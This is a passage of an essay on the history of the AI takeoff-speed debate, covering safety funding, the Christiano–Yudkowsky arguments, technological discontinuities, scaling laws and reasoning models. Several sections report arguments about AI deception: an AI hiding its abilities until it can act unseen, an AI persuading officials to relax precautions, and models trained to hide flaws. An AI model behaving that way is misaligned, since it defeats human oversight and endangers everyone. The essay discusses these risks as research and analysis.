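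Ord's advice can be reconciled with the essay he wrote with Cotton-Barratt, which recommended technical work on fast takeoff. A field can spend most of its effort on growing and still focus its technical research on the scenario that leaves the least time to prepare.

Brian Tomasik, who wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk essay on AI and suffering, called the argument for working on hard takeoffs reasonable but doubted that it settled the matter. He thought hard takeoffs might be too improbable to deserve priority, and that people who started early could influence how society approached a soft one. Bostrom had argued that better solutions would make most early preparations for a slow takeoff obsolete. Tomasik replied that some early work lasts, such as the limits on important algorithms that mathematicians proved decades ago. Early ideas can last too, even bad ones, and he gave the example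 of news stories about AI risk that still used images from the *Terminator* films.

Tomasik also thought that people generally gain more from better predicting what will happen than from refining their estimates of each outcome's value. A medieval philosopher could have worked out which act of devotion had the greatest potential reward, but would have done better to ask whether God existed. Likewise, a researcher who studies only an unlikely kind of takeoff may learn little about the world she will probably live in, and may miss a better opportunity there. He suggested focusing on a takeoff that lasts a few years, which neither side's usual example covers.

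The early history offers some support for the idea that work on AI risk attracts more work. *Superintelligence* drew a good deal of attention to the subject years before language models were impressive. Tomasik wrote most of his essay in May 2014, shortly before the book came out. By February 2015, Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates had all spoken about AI risk, and almost every major news outlet had covered it. Tomasik said this had happened far sooner than he had imagined.

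### Did the extra work arrive?

The number of people working on AI safety has grown greatly since then. *Safety Research & Resources* gives about 600 full-time-equivalent staff in technical safety in 2025, growing by 21 per cent a year, and about 500 in governance and policy, growing by 30 per cent. These figures cover organisations that explicitly describe their work as AI safety. The careers charity 80,000 Hours counts several thousand people when it includes researchers at universities and the major AI companies.

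Estimates of the number of people working on technical safety in 2015 and 2016 range from about 30 to more than 100, depending on who is included. That number therefore grew roughly 6-fold to 20-fold by 2025. In the worked example, this growth would still make work on fast takeoff more valuable than work on gradual takeoff, but by a factor of 1.5 to 5 instead of 25.

Funding for AI safety has also grown. Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $500,000 in 2016. Now called Coefficient Giving, it has since given $36 million to Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, according to Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). The safety laboratory FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had secured that amount in 2025. The adviser Longview directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure, and *AI safety funder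 bulletin* reports that the total on Longview's website then rose from $89 million to $266 million in the first half of 2026.

Governments and AI companies now pay for some of the work. Britain's AI Security Institute launched an alignment fund in July 2025 with over £15 million, and had increased it to £27 million by the time it announced the first 60 grants. The chipmaker NVIDIA has pledged computing worth $250 million over five years to safety researchers in Britain, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026).

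All this is still far below the scale that Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagined. In 2023 Britain alone had about 690,000 green jobs, although most of them were unrelated to research. Safety funding may also be fragile. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that several of the largest donors have much of their wealth tied up in AI, so a crash in AI company valuations would reduce their giving. One commenter on a draft thought this might not matter much, since safety funding would be worth less if AI stalled.

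Treating this growth as the extra work that a gradual takeoff brings is a problem, because most of these people joined while AI was still below human level, before any takeoff had started. Their work will be available even if the takeoff is fast. The 2014 argument gave early researchers so much leverage because it assumed a fast takeoff in a world that had hardly noticed AI. Gradual progress up to human level has largely ruled out that case. One more researcher is now a small part of the total whether the remaining steps take two months or ten years. The ratio that matters now depends on how much further work a slow takeoff would still allow.

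### What companies will do anyway

In 2022 Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research described how the expected speed of takeoff changes a safety researcher's job. If takeoff is fast, the danger never becomes much more obvious, and the people who worry about catastrophe will do most of the research, so they should simply try to solve the technical problem. In a gradual takeoff, companies will run into many alignment problems in their ordinary products and work on them for their own reasons. Safety researchers then need to predict which parts of the problem the companies will neglect.

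Shlegeris had changed his mind about some well-known proposals for this reason. One was to use existing AI systems to help people judge the answers of a new one. He had thought only alignment specialists would pursue this idea, but he came to think companies would obviously do a simple version of it. The specialists' contribution was to work out how far such methods could go.

The hundredfold increase in the worked example is an average over the whole problem, and the increase could be much smaller in some areas. If companies spend heavily on making chatbots polite and little on detecting deception, work on detecting deception might be only 4 times greater in a gradual takeoff than in a fast one, and research on it would be equally valuable in both.

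John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, doubted that gradual progress would make the danger obvious. He argued that companies will fix the problems customers notice and train their systems to hide the rest. A common training method rewards a model for answers that human raters like, so it can reward an answer that only looks right. Shlegeris replied that people would notice when systems they used every day were slightly misaligned. He pointed to Facebook's news feed, which selected posts for clicks in a way that people somewhat disliked, and added that small AI disasters would also make the risk more obvious. Wentworth answered that a company changes such a feed when users dislike it, but that nobody complains about a harm nobody has traced to the feed.

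Under the formula, Wentworth's objection that outside help won't come favours preparing for gradual takeoff rather than fast takeoff. If hidden problems get no more work in a gradual takeoff than in a fast one, extra work on them has the same marginal effect in both, and gradual takeoff counts for four times as much because it is four times as probable. The main reason to work on hidden problems would then be that they could be fatal in a gradual takeoff.

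Another reply to Shlegeris was that even a long takeoff is too short if the necessary research takes longer, and extra staff may not speed the research up. New ideas can also take decades to win general acceptance, as plate tectonics did. Ord had raised the same consideration in 2014 but was unsure how much weight to give it, because the examples he knew from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

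### Prosaic alignment

Leverage can also be a reason to focus on a particular kind of AI. In November 2016 Paul Christiano argued that alignment researchers should give the most attention to "prosaic" AI, meaning AI that can match human behaviour without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. Such AI might be a much larger version of the learning systems of the time. He thought there was a reasonable chance, more than 10 per cent, that people would build general AI this way.

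He argued that researchers should start early despite the worry about nearsightedness. They didn't know in 2016 exactly how a future prosaic AI would be designed, but he thought most of the missing details made little difference to the alignment proposals then available. Even if the right approach depended entirely on one unknown detail, researchers could bet on the most likely possibility. If that bet had a one in three chance of being correct, waiting to find out would make their work at most three times as efficient.

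He also used a version of the leverage argument, applying it to when AI would arrive rather than how fast it would take off. He guessed that, because of diminishing returns, an hour of alignment work was perhaps 10 times as important if powerful AI arrived within 15 years as if it came later. AI that came that soon was more likely to be prosaic, since there would be less time to discover a new theory of intelligence. This gave him a reason to study neural networks. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had started from a different neglected scenario, so they had used the same reasoning to defend the field's attention to recursive self-improvement.

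Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that aligning prosaic AI was probably impossible. Christiano answered that impossibility is very hard to establish, but that a convincing argument for it would be extremely useful. If people knew they couldn't make such systems safe, they would have a strong reason to agree not to build them, but they would need to know well in advance.

His bet didn't require him to expect a sudden jump, and it has held up better than the bet on self-rewriting AI because companies later built their most capable systems by scaling up neural networks.

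### Short timelines

The belief that the earliest and fastest scenarios deserve the most attention is still common, and Forethought challenged the part about dates in January 2026. It adds a term that Cotton-Barratt's formula leaves out, which is how good the future would be if people did prevent an AI takeover:

value of safety work = probability of the scenario × reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

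Two researchers estimated the last term by multiplying the chances of avoiding several other disasters. One estimated that, if AI automates AI research by 2035, there is an 80 per cent chance of avoiding an extreme concentration of power, 96 per cent of avoiding other catastrophes, 65 per cent of having enough people with good values in charge, and 55 per cent of those people then reasoning and cooperating well, which gives a product of 0.27. The same researcher's figure for 2027 was 0.21, mainly because a faster takeoff would make it easier for a few people to seize power. The other researcher's figures were much lower, at 0.068 for 2035 and 0.044 for 2027, but the ratio between the two dates was similar.

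On these estimates, the future is worth 30 to 50 per cent more if the critical period comes in 2035 than in 2027. Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in 2035 would need to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in 2027 to do as much good. Forethought thinks some experienced researchers could do that. For work on improving the future if takeover is avoided, it favours preparing for a critical period more than ten years away.

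The numbers are guesses, and Forethought says they could easily have come out in the opposite order on a different day. They are also too small to outweigh a large difference in leverage. If a future that follows a fast takeoff were worth a third less than one that follows a gradual takeoff, the 25 to 1 advantage in the worked example would fall only to about 17 to 1.

Forethought's point about growing resources matters more. Forethought says the effective altruism community, which funds much of AI safety, has historically grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. At that rate, it would be 2 to 6 times as large in 2035 as in 2027. A donor who invests her money, or a researcher who trains others, may also be able to contribute several times as much in 2035 as in 2027. If her contribution grows as fast as everyone else's, her share of the total doesn't shrink, and the earlier date loses the advantage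 of having fewer people at work on it.

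## The 2018 case for gradual takeoff and the replies to it

In October 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself. It ran on four of Google's specialised chips and surpassed the best human players after three days. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for his side of the argument with Hanson, who had thought that accumulated knowledge mattered more than architecture. AlphaGo Zero used none of what people had learned about Go over centuries, and played better without it. Its design was also simpler than its predecessor's, with one neural network instead of two. In about two years, computers had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any of them, though no program had rewritten itself. Yudkowsky admitted that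 he had lost money betting against progress that fast.

Hanson replied that the debate had been about whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Programmers had long had simple general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more, and doubted that it was anywhere near the last one needed. He had answered an earlier claim about Go on Overcoming Bias by saying that innovations come in many sizes, but big ones are rare and most of the value comes from small ones.

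Go has exact rules, so a program can generate unlimited experience by playing itself, but no program can practise on the world economy that way. Yudkowsky acknowledged this but pointed out that humans had the same rules and still took centuries to learn to play well. One reader who leaned toward Hanson proposed the better test of whether AI systems in general kept getting more capable without getting more complex. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecasting researcher, later commented under Yudkowsky's essay that much the same could be said of GPT-2 and GPT-3, in which a simple standard design with a lot of computing power beat many specialised programs. That supports Yudkowsky on architecture, but those models also learned from a vast amount of human writing, which is the kind of content Hanson had said a mind would need.

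### Weaker versions first

Hanson had expected the first human-level machines to be copies of human brains, but by 2018 machine learning had advanced much faster than brain scanning. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Astral Codex Ten) that the "gradualist torch" then passed to Paul Christiano, who published the essay "Takeoff speeds" in February 2018.

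Christiano argues that a worse version of a machine is easier to build than a better one, so it usually comes first. An AI slightly worse than an incredibly powerful one would still be very powerful, so it would have almost as large an effect on the world. He concludes that the world will already have changed a great deal by the time the incredibly powerful AI arrives.

He expected investors to make sure of this. If a company could raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, somebody could almost certainly have raised half as much six months earlier, trained an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and made huge profits in the meantime. Christiano thought history fit this pattern very well, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

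By his test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing a little under 3 per cent a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 per cent a year. In a fast takeoff, growth might jump from 3 per cent to 3,000 per cent without a period at around 30 per cent in between.

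In two hypothetical worlds, AI can do any job a person can, so total output is human output plus AI output. In both, human output starts at 100 and grows by 3 per cent a year. In the first world, AI output starts at 1.4 and triples every year. In the second, it starts at 0.0014 and grows tenfold every year.

| Year | World output if AI output triples each year | World output if AI output grows tenfold each year |
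|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 100 |
| 1 | 107 | 103 |
| 2 | 119 | 106 |
| 3 | 147 | 111 |
| 4 | 226 | 127 |
| 5 | 456 | 256 |

In both worlds, output doubles between year 4 and year 5. In the first, it has already more than doubled over the previous four years, so takeoff counts as slow. In the second, it has grown by only 27 per cent, so takeoff counts as fast. Yet AI output grows at a constant rate in both worlds, without a jump. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that an AI can improve smoothly and still fail Christiano's test for slow takeoff.

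Christiano replied to that post with a version of this arithmetic, which puts the dividing line at roughly a tripling each year. He thought the economic output of advanced AI was then growing faster than that, but he expected the growth to slow, partly because people and AI will be more productive together than apart for a while, and partly because more AI researchers can't double the pace of research without more computers. However, if most AI systems work on improving AI while most people do other jobs, AI research could speed up well before AI produces much of the world's output.

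"Slow" is a misleading name for the takeoff Christiano expected, in which AI would cause runaway growth by helping to build better AI. That is essentially an intelligence explosion. In 2021 he described AI doubling the speed of AI research as a whole, then doubling it again after perhaps six months, and again after another three. Astral Codex Ten reports that he also gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

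In his reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff to between 40 and 50 per cent. But nearly all of that probability now lay in scenarios close to the dividing line. He gave less than 10 per cent to the most abrupt ones, which Rob Bensinger of MIRI had likened to teleportation. Only these resemble the basement scenario. Christiano had therefore moved closer to Yudkowsky on how fast growth might speed up, but further from him on whether AI would arrive without warning.

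### Chimpanzees, secret ingredients and thresholds

Christiano considered the difference between humans and chimpanzees the best argument for a fast takeoff. He answered that evolution had hardly selected chimpanzees for science or technology at all. When nobody is trying to improve something, a small change may improve it enormously. Alexander compares this to a company that makes brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department. When it finally does, sales leap from almost nothing to millions. AI companies are always looking for ways to make their products more useful, so they are unlikely to miss such an easy gain for long.

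Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that evolution's aims didn't matter. Brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals could also build nuclear power plants, so AI developers might also come across a small change that adds a huge range of abilities at once. This is a good reason to think that such changes exist, though Christiano's answer gives good grounds to doubt that a crowded industry would find one suddenly after missing every weaker version of it. Alexander came away convinced that nobody should put much weight on the chimpanzee comparison.

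Another argument for a jump is that general intelligence may need some insight without which nothing works. Christiano said that important technologies had rarely depended on such an insight, and that past successes in AI had depended little on key insights. He asked for the best counterexamples. Yudkowsky named the Wright brothers, nuclear fission and AlphaGo, as well as AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts protein shapes and whose results had shocked specialists.

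Christiano thought Yudkowsky overestimated the jump in Go. A single programmer could once write one of the best Go programs, so when a large laboratory started spending serious money on the problem, it could make a few years of progress at once. Getting that far ahead is much harder in an industry that has already spent hundreds of billions of dollars. Yudkowsky answered that money often goes to the wrong place. People spent plenty on transport before 1903 and on weapons before 1942, but the first aeroplane and the first nuclear reactor came from small side projects. He thought the AI that ended the world might likewise be an odd prototype that the rest of a trillion-dollar industry had overlooked.

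Yudkowsky accepted much of Christiano's argument about thresholds. An AI above a certain level might be able to keep learning until it masters any subject, while one below it gets stuck. Christiano argued that if this ability is valuable, designers will want it early and will put up with a slow or expensive system to get it, so the first AI above the threshold would be weak. Yudkowsky found that very plausible, but he said it didn't show how long the AI would stay weak once its owners, excited by the result, gave it a hundred times as much computing power.

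Christiano wrote that an AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before one that is great at it. Yudkowsky objected that the mediocre one might come only a month earlier, or an hour. He pointed again to the nuclear pile, which behaves completely differently at a *k* of 0.999 and a *k* of 1.001. Christiano replied that human researchers already improve AI at some speed, and that AI will overtake them when it is about as fast as they are. At that point, AI would take more like a year than ten seconds to double its impact.

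The arithmetic of the pile partly supports Christiano. A pile below the threshold still multiplies neutrons that come from outside, and people constantly supply AI with improvements from outside. If each improvement leads directly to an average of *k* more, one human improvement becomes 2 in total when *k* is 0.5, 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 100 when *k* is 0.99. AI research would therefore speed up noticeably before AI could sustain the process alone. The amount of warning depends on how long *k* takes to rise from 0.5 to 1. If it takes five years, people will notice, but if one new design raises *k* that much in a week, Yudkowsky is right about a fast takeoff.

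### How often technologies jump

Christiano and Yudkowsky both kept appealing to the history of technology, and Alexander complained that there are enough examples to support any conclusion. The research group AI Impacts tried to count the examples. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) began with a search for cases that looked like sudden progress, including suggestions from the public, and had expanded to 38 trends by April 2020.

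The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump counts as 95 years. They recorded every jump of more than ten years, called those of at least a hundred years large, and judged separately whether each jump clearly departed from the earlier trend.

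They found 88 jumps of more than ten years, in 20 of the 38 trends. Many came from records so patchy that the jump might not mean much. Only ten events caused a jump that was both large and clear. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, lists them:

- the Pyramid of Djoser, in the height of structures;
- the steamship *Great Eastern*, in the size of ships;
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables, in the speed of a short message;
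- the Paris Gun of the First World War, in the altitude of man-made objects;
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight, in the speed of crossing the ocean;
- the George Washington Bridge, in the length of a bridge span;
- the first nuclear weapons, in explosive power per unit of weight;
- the first intercontinental missile, in the speed of delivering a weapon;
- a ceramic superconductor discovered in 1987, in the temperature at which superconductors work.

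Thirty-two per cent of the trends contained at least one large, clear jump. This overstates how common such jumps are, because the researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to have them. *A prior for technological discontinuities* started from a list of 50 technologies, found big jumps in 12 of them, and guessed that closer study would find large, clear jumps in about 4 of the 50, or 8 per cent. A commenter replied that even this might be too high.

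An average trend had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of a large, clear jump in any one year, but such jumps accounted for 14 per cent of all the progress. The first figure is more relevant to whether AI will jump next year, and the second to whether the step to human-level AI will be part of a jump. Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

Many of the jumps were in things that hardly anyone was trying to maximise. The 16 trends that measured a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Nuclear weapons put explosive power per unit of weight about 7,000 years ahead of its previous trend, but did not clearly make a given amount of destruction cheaper. This fits Christiano's explanation of the chimpanzees. Companies, by contrast, try hard to make AI useful. AI Impacts'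 companion page, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, put the default chance of a jump quite low and called the arguments that AI is a special case "uncompelling, but not decisively so".

Other findings support Yudkowsky's view. Aeroplanes got faster gradually for years, but they couldn't set the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When one did in 1919, the record speed rose about fourfold at once. An AI might similarly improve for years before it is reliable enough to do a certain job alone, and then take over that job within months. Grace also noticed that 15 of the trends had sharp changes in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. So a jump may be a sign that progress will stay fast.

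The study provides less evidence about AI itself. Its two AI trends were chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and an image-recognition contest, and neither jumped more than ten years ahead of its trend. It did not cover Go, Yudkowsky's main example. Ten years is also a very high threshold for AI. In 2008 the best chess program was about four years ahead of the trend, which is too little to count as a jump in the study, but a project with the same lead in general AI might be able to dominate the world.

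### The missing rebuttal

In April 2019, a user of the forum LessWrong noted that no established researcher had published a full reply in the 14 months since Christiano and AI Impacts made their cases for gradual takeoff. The longer this continued, the less weight the user gave to the possibility that believers in fast takeoff were right.

Bensinger answered that MIRI still disagreed but had not found time to write up its views. Some of his colleagues suspected the world already had more than enough computing power for general AI, so a new method could use it all immediately. They also thought general AI was more likely to need new ideas. He compared the disagreement to an argument about nuclear bombs before anyone understood the physics, in which one side imagines a better kind of TNT and the other imagines a small sun.

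Nate Soares of MIRI thought the word "discontinuity" misrepresented his position, because he did not think an AI had to leap ahead in the middle of its training. He expected people to build AI in different ways, and thought some new system might learn on a much steeper curve than anything before it and pass all of human knowledge in an afternoon. Grace replied that she used "discontinuity" to mean just that, a new system that does much better than the previous one.

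Lukas Gloor, another participant, described how a takeoff could be abrupt even if ability rose along a smooth curve. Companies release new systems every few months, so if the curve is steep enough around human level, a project two months ahead of its rivals could have a decisive advantage.

These replies did more to explain the disagreement than to settle it. Readers who didn't already expect a new idea to produce a much steeper curve found little in them to change their minds.

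### Why output may be the wrong measure

Kokotajlo, a main author of the AI Impacts study, criticised Christiano's test in 2020. He argued that people worried about AI should care most about the point of no return, when humanity loses most of its ability to prevent a disaster. Better AI would cause both faster economic growth and the point of no return, but the two might require different abilities and take different amounts of time to follow. An AI that helps companies can speed up growth only once they adopt it, whereas an AI seeking power only has to neutralise its opponents.

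He gave the European conquests as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and other peoples could do little to reverse it. Growth in world output did not accelerate sharply until around 1850. Economists have also observed that a technology such as the steam engine or the electric dynamo can slow growth at first, because businesses have to reorganise before they benefit from it.

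Kokotajlo then described two futures in which the test would give the wrong answer. In one, new AI products take years to spread through the economy. Everyone can see that AI is becoming powerful, there are minor accidents to learn from, and power is spread among many groups with different kinds of AI. But growth jumps from 3 per cent to 300 per cent because several years of inventions reach the market together. Under the test, this counts as a fast takeoff, even though people had years of warning.

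In the other future, a government takes over the country's largest computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The AI is too expensive to transform the economy, but clever enough to talk officials into relaxing their precautions, and the point of no return soon passes. Economic output then doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. By the test, this counts as a slow takeoff, even though people had almost no warning.

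Christiano told Kokotajlo that he still expected growth to speed up first. He thought companies would be able to develop and release AI products much faster than earlier technologies, so even a system that would be replaced by a better one within months or a few years could affect output. His reply addresses the first scenario better than the second.

Yudkowsky made a more extreme version of the objection when he and Christiano argued online in September 2021. He expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone, partly because regulation would limit AI's economic effects but would not stop an AI that wanted to kill people. He said scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that did it in an hour would save almost no time, because trials and approvals cause the delay. He expected the world to end before ordinary people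 could buy a self-driving car, even if the technology worked some years earlier.

Deception was another reason to expect little warning. An AI that could hide 95 per cent of what it was doing would know that people might catch it, so it would behave well until it could hide everything, and then act. The gain in ability might be small, but people would see nothing until it was too late.

Christiano answered that regulations vary between countries and that somebody would allow factories, robots, solar panels and data centres. Yudkowsky's argument is probably right for medicine and housing, but it is weaker for software, which companies can sell without anyone's approval. Yudkowsky conceded that a large jump in income was most likely in lightly regulated businesses such as AI coding.

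### What they could test before a takeoff

Christiano made many predictions about the years before AI had drastic effects. He expected coding assistants to start out poor, improve gradually, and greatly speed up programming during that time. He thought Codex, a code-writing model that OpenAI had released that summer, might earn less than $10 million a year at first and then roughly double its income each year. He also expected investment in AI to rise into the trillions of dollars. He would be wrong if AI instead went from useless to superhuman in one valuable field after another, or if a small project beat an industry that had spent a hundred times as much.

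Yudkowsky found it harder to name an observation that would count against his view. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex made no progress for five years, or if it took a massive leap within two. He did think his model more or less ruled out trillions of dollars of investment and revenue before the end. He also agreed that growth of 10 per cent a year in world output, clearly due to AI, would look like the beginning of the future Christiano expected. Later they found one narrow question that both could answer with a number: how soon an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

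Other parts of the dispute offered nothing to bet on. Yudkowsky's main claims were that there is a core of general intelligence that some system will eventually find, and that past some threshold self-improvement accelerates out of control. On his view, evidence for either claim would appear only shortly before the end of the world, and years of smooth progress beforehand would be only weak evidence against them. It is even harder to test whether an AI is hiding its abilities, because an AI that succeeds looks the same as one that isn't hiding anything.

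The output test has a similar flaw. If output doubled over four years, that would settle the test in Christiano's favour, perhaps years before output could double in one. The test could be settled in Yudkowsky's favour only after output had doubled within a year or humanity had died out.

Christiano accepted that a theory could be true without making early predictions. But he said its supporters then couldn't claim that events had proved them right, as Yudkowsky had claimed about AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2. This is fair, and it also applies to the gradual view whenever its supporters find a weaker predecessor only after the fact. Yudkowsky pointed out that even the first nuclear pile had a predecessor that almost worked, if you count the same pile an hour earlier.

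Yudkowsky did change his mind on one point that events could test, finding it more plausible than before that the world could spend some time with AI at interesting levels short of superintelligence. His reason was that a system might reach human level or somewhat above without rewriting itself. He wrote that AI systems had become general with much simpler designs than he had expected in 2008, and that they improved quickly simply by being given more computing power, though he also took this as a sign that reality was even further from Hanson's view than his own was.

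## How language-model progress compared with the expectations

Language models now have enough history to test the basement scenario that Yudkowsky and others prepared for, one expectation at a time.

| Expectation | Result by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| A new insight rather than scaling | Mostly scaling, helped by two important new methods |
| A small team | Teams of hundreds at large companies |
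| Little computing power | Enormous and fast-growing amounts |
| Hand-written code rather than training | Training, by a short program |
| Little effect on the world beforehand | Very wide use and heavy investment, but no jump in world output |
| A quick pass through the human range | A few years in mathematics, unfinished in office work |
| One project far ahead | Leads of weeks or months, and once of about a year |

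A small team could still find a new design next year and set off an intelligence explosion from a basement, but it would do so in a world that already has powerful AI and a huge industry looking for improvements.

### Buying better models

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published what they called scaling laws. They had trained language models of many sizes and measured each one's loss, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A loss of 3 means that the model typically gives the right word a chance of about 1 in 20. When nothing else held a model back, its loss followed a simple rule:

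loss ∝ (computing power)^−0.05

Ten times as much computing power therefore multiplies the loss by about 0.89. A loss of 3 falls to 2.67, and the typical chance rises to about 1 in 14. Similar rules held for the number of parameters and the amount of text. Making the network deeper and narrower, or shallower and wider, had little effect.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected the details of how to scale language models. They found that developers were building models too large and training them on too little text. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, beat DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher, using about the same computing power and more than four times as much text. The discovery helped companies scale better but didn't give them an alternative to scaling.

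GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019 and could write a few coherent paragraphs. GPT-3, a year later, had 175 billion and largely the same design. It could translate a sentence or answer a question after seeing a few examples. OpenAI kept the size of GPT-4 secret in 2023, but outside estimates suggest that its training took about 70 times as much computing power as GPT-3's. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of candidates on a bar exam for lawyers, where its predecessor had scored around the bottom tenth. (Eric Martínez later argued that the comparison flattered GPT-4.)

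Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. A home computer doing a trillion a second would need 10,000 years. The teams also grew, from six people on the GPT-2 paper to 31 on the GPT-3 paper and well over 200 credited by OpenAI for GPT-4. Computing has continued to grow. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year and that spending on computing by Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, is growing fourfold a year.

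Reaching a level of capability first costs much more than matching it later. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rates models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A version of GPT-3.5 from June 2023 scores 113. Ten months later Microsoft released phi-3-mini, which scores 117 and is small enough to run on a phone. Someone in a basement can thus run a model about as capable as one that recently required a data centre, but in the scenario, someone in a basement had to reach that capability before anyone with a data centre.

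The brain runs on about 20 watts, so designs far more efficient than today's are possible. Byrnes still expects somebody to find one. The first systems with broad abilities needed enormous computing power, but this does not show that every such system must.

### Were there any new architectures?

The strongest candidate for a new insight is the transformer, the network design behind all the GPT models. Eight researchers working at Google published it in June 2017. Most earlier networks for text read one word at a time and carried forward a running summary. A transformer compares all the words in a passage with one another at once and calculates how much each should influence the others. Many chips can share this work, which makes very large models practical.

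The transformer fit the early expectation that a small team could find an important new architecture, but a fast takeoff did not follow. The largest version took three and a half days to train on eight chips. It scored about 2 points higher than the previous best system on a standard test of English–German translation, and its inventors published how it worked. Most of what the architecture made possible came over the following years, as companies spent more and more on larger versions.

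The other candidate is reasoning trained by reinforcement learning, which OpenAI introduced with its o1 models in September 2024. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. In training, it attempts many problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens the kinds of working that led to correct answers. On a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 12 per cent of the problems and o1 solved 74 per cent.

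This was a new way of training transformers rather than a new architecture, but it was still an insight, and it sped up progress. Epoch's index rose by 6 points a year before September 2024 and has risen by 14 a year since. The trend lines for the two periods are also about 5 points apart at that date, a gap equal to roughly nine months of progress at the old rate.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight possible curves, from a straight line to one that becomes infinite at a fixed date, by how well each predicted results that were not used to fit it. On three of four measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact pattern is uncertain. These three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers easily. The fourth,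 which gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, showed no speed-up. An earlier Epoch AI estimate dated the change in the index to April 2024, five months before o1 came out, so the cause is also uncertain.

Yudkowsky could reply that the decisive idea, which Astral Codex Ten calls the "secret sauce", hasn't been found yet. Reasoning training shows that such ideas still matter after years of scaling. It moved its discoverers ahead by some months' worth of progress and made later progress faster, but the gain was far smaller than the jump he had in mind.

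### Short programs and very large files

In *Levels of Organization*, Yudkowsky planned a mind whose builders would design its senses, concepts and thoughts. For GPT-3, people instead wrote a short program, and training produced the rest, including its concepts. The programmer Andrej Karpathy's published version of GPT-2 has about 600 lines of code, half for the network and half for training it. By comparison, GPT-3's parameters, stored at two bytes each, fill 350 gigabytes.

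Language-model progress partly supports both sides of the 2008 debate. Yudkowsky had inferred from the size of the genome that a fairly simple design could learn to be intelligent, and 600 lines of code is simpler than he expected. Hanson had said that a mind would need a vast amount of content, and the models needed a good part of the Internet. But he had pointed to Cyc, whose staff entered everyday knowledge piece by piece, whereas the models learned from ordinary text using a general method.

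The result most resembles the short program with a huge learned part that luzr, a reader of *Hard Takeoff*, suggested in 2008. Rewriting those 600 lines would not by itself give a model new knowledge, which rules out the fastest version of self-improvement, at least for this kind of AI. Language models do now speed up AI research in other ways.

### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

A small improvement in predicting text can make a large difference to what a model can do. When OpenAI tested GPT-3 models of different sizes on three-digit addition, those with up to about 6 billion parameters got fewer than 1 per cent of the answers right. The 13-billion-parameter model got about 8 per cent, and the full model got 80 per cent. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of such cases. They called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could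 have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford argued in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how the tests were scored. A test that requires an exact answer gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it gets all *n* steps right with probability *pⁿ*.

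| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of 10 in a row | Chance of 100 in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | almost 0 |
| 80% | 11% | almost 0 |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The first column can rise steadily while the others stay near zero and then shoot up. When the Stanford researchers gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct sums, its improvement looked smooth. They also found that over 92 per cent of the apparent jumps in a large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring methods, neither of which gave partial credit.

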